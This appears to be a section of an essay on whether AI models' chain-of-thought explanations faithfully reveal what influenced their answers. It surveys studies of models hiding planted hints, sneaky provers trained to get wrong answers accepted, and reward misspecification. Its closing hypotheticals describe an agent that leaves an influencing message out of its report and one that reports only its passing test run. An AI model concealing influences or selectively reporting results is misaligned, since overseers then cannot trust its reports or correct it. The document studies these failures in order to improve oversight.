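The undercut in the first row is a valid objection to merging, and the overseer should hold the patch. But it doesn't address the agent's actual reason for recommending the merge. The agent can write the missing test, and it will still recommend the next patch if the team is in a hurry. The overseer can discover this only through the reruns, and the last one requires them to suspect that a message the report never mentions influenced the agent.

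When a system computes its answer from an argument graph, the graph faithfully shows how the system got from the arguments and their scores to the answer. But if a model supplied those arguments and scores, it may have done so for reasons the graph doesn't show.

### Planted hints

Researchers measure faithfulness with similar reruns. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

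Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They found that a suggestion from a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answer, could change models' answers without the models mentioning it in their chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later cases in which reasoning models used a hint but denied seeing one.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer in the metadata and a way to exploit the grading. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that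 it is faithful. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open-weight models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. The exact figures depend on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. An overseer who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint. (Henselmans and colleagues' models likewise often justified a verdict with a different kind of argument from the one in their reasoning.)

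An agent is more likely to meet such influences in files and messages than in a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested such influences on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling refugees, the model could learn whether the user was liberal or conservative. The user's message or a tool supplied this information, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When the answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

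All 15 models recorded that decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A second AI judge gave higher rates for every model, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and to explain how each source had shaped the answer, which is close to asking for a list of premises. The instruction narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A format that requires sources therefore doesn't ensure that a model will name the source that influenced its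 answer.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still reflect part of the model's reasoning. In their tests on three small models, when adding a hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60 percent of cases in one setting. In those cases, the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

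They also sampled many explanations for each question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one of Gemma 3 4B's explanations mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90 percent. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89 percent of the time, but someone who read only one would usually miss it. The objection does show that attacking the stated steps can still be useful, because those steps may carry part of the hint's influence on the answer. But an overseer can't attack a decisive premise that the explanation leaves out, whether the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful.

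### When the written steps carry the answer

Some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing out the steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models followed the altered step 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 18 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter models. Without written steps, every capable model did no better than chance on four or more swaps.

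On such a task, an overseer who corrects a premise can expect the answer to change. But the task is artificial, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning, so fewer tasks force them to write down their steps, though they may still do so by habit. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models hints that they had to decode. The models, which had not been told to conceal the decoding, tended to write it out even when they could have done it silently.

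Even if some steps matter, the text doesn't reliably show which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance as follows:

importance = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

One study estimated a model's probability of reaching the correct answer from different points in a solution by having it finish the solution 50 times from each point. In one geometry solution, two self-checks looked alike, but the first made no difference, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far worse than was possible using the measured probabilities. A critic trained for the task did reasonably well on wrong solutions and poorly on correct ones.

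Premise links do not solve this problem, because they record what a step logically depends on, not what changed the model's answer. A low score is also ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the step or may have been able to reach the same conclusion without it.

Faithful reasoning does not guarantee that the overseer will reach a correct verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that looked for security flaws in code. They altered an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, which changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated step reflected something the model used.

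Three AI judges could not assess the reasoning reliably, even with the code and a reference answer. They matched the human label for 42 percent of one model's analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53 percent. All three judges accepted a model's false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory before copying it. The claim is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character. An overseer who knew that could have undermined the argument. When the researchers required quoted code as evidence for every condition of a vulnerability, the judges accepted almost none of the analyses.

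### Training models to be checkable

If developers reward a model for outputs that survive attack, it may learn to write arguments that are easy to check, or only arguments that are hard to fault. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's solutions as checkable if a verifier accepts the correct ones and nobody using a similar model can get a wrong one accepted, and as merely hard to fault if they meet only the first condition.

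They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, in repeated rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that do.
3. Both kinds of solution go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

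The researchers tested whether this helped people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Solutions from a model trained only for correct answers became harder to judge, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

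The checkable model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put their accuracy at 60 and 80 percent respectively. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar but weak tension between accuracy and legibility among twelve open models that had not been trained to be checkable. They gave parts of each model's reasoning to weaker models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the problem. On this measure, the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh, but Kimi K2, among the three most accurate, ranked first.

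Kirchner and colleagues used the same training to produce a sneaky prover, with a reward that favoured wrong answers. Its errors became subtler, and contractors in a pilot study caught fewer of them in later rounds. The researchers warn that the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

A third experiment came closer to an overseer's position by rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. Provers that exploited a weak verifier ended up answering less than 20 percent of questions correctly. Retraining the verifier on their solutions generally made it harder to fool, but another part of the pilot found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. Using known answers in the reward pushes a model towards checkable arguments, but overseers lack those answers for the questions on which they most need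 help. Without known answers, a model can gain as much by stating fewer premises or wording them vaguely as by being right.

Kirchner and colleagues also worry that rewarding legible reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to translate it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a translator. It kept the solver's accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.9 percent against 57.0, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3 percent. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

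Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because it keeps the solver's final answer, a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it. An overseer who refutes the translation learns nothing about the solver's reasoning. They also point out that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to convince the verifier of a wrong answer.

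Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways the reasoning can become less informative. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning.

### When an argument's origin does not matter

A good reply to all these worries is that an argument an overseer can check on its merits is useful whatever its origin. If a proof checker accepts every line of a proof, nobody needs to know why a model wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues take this view and hold that correctness matters more than understanding the model, especially when the stakes are high.

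The reply works best for a single output in which every step is strict and the overseer can confirm the premises independently. Defeasible arguments are less secure, because the way a model found the evidence can undercut them. Suppose the agent ran ten sets of tests on its patch and reported only the one that passed. The premise that those tests passed is true, and passing tests are normally a good sign, but the selection removes most of their value as evidence. To accept the patch, the overseer needs a record of every test run, but doesn't need to know the agent's motives.

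An overseer who accepts an argument after checking only part of it is trusting the process that produced the rest. If the model chose its conclusion first, it may have filled in the other steps with whatever the overseer would accept.

An overseer may have to decide questions about the agent itself, such as whether it can merge patches without review, whether it favours one supplier, or whether correcting a premise today will prevent the same mistake tomorrow. The overseer cannot settle any of these questions from a sound argument for one patch. They have to vary what the agent sees, for example by giving it a log full of failed tests, and check whether it still recommends merging.
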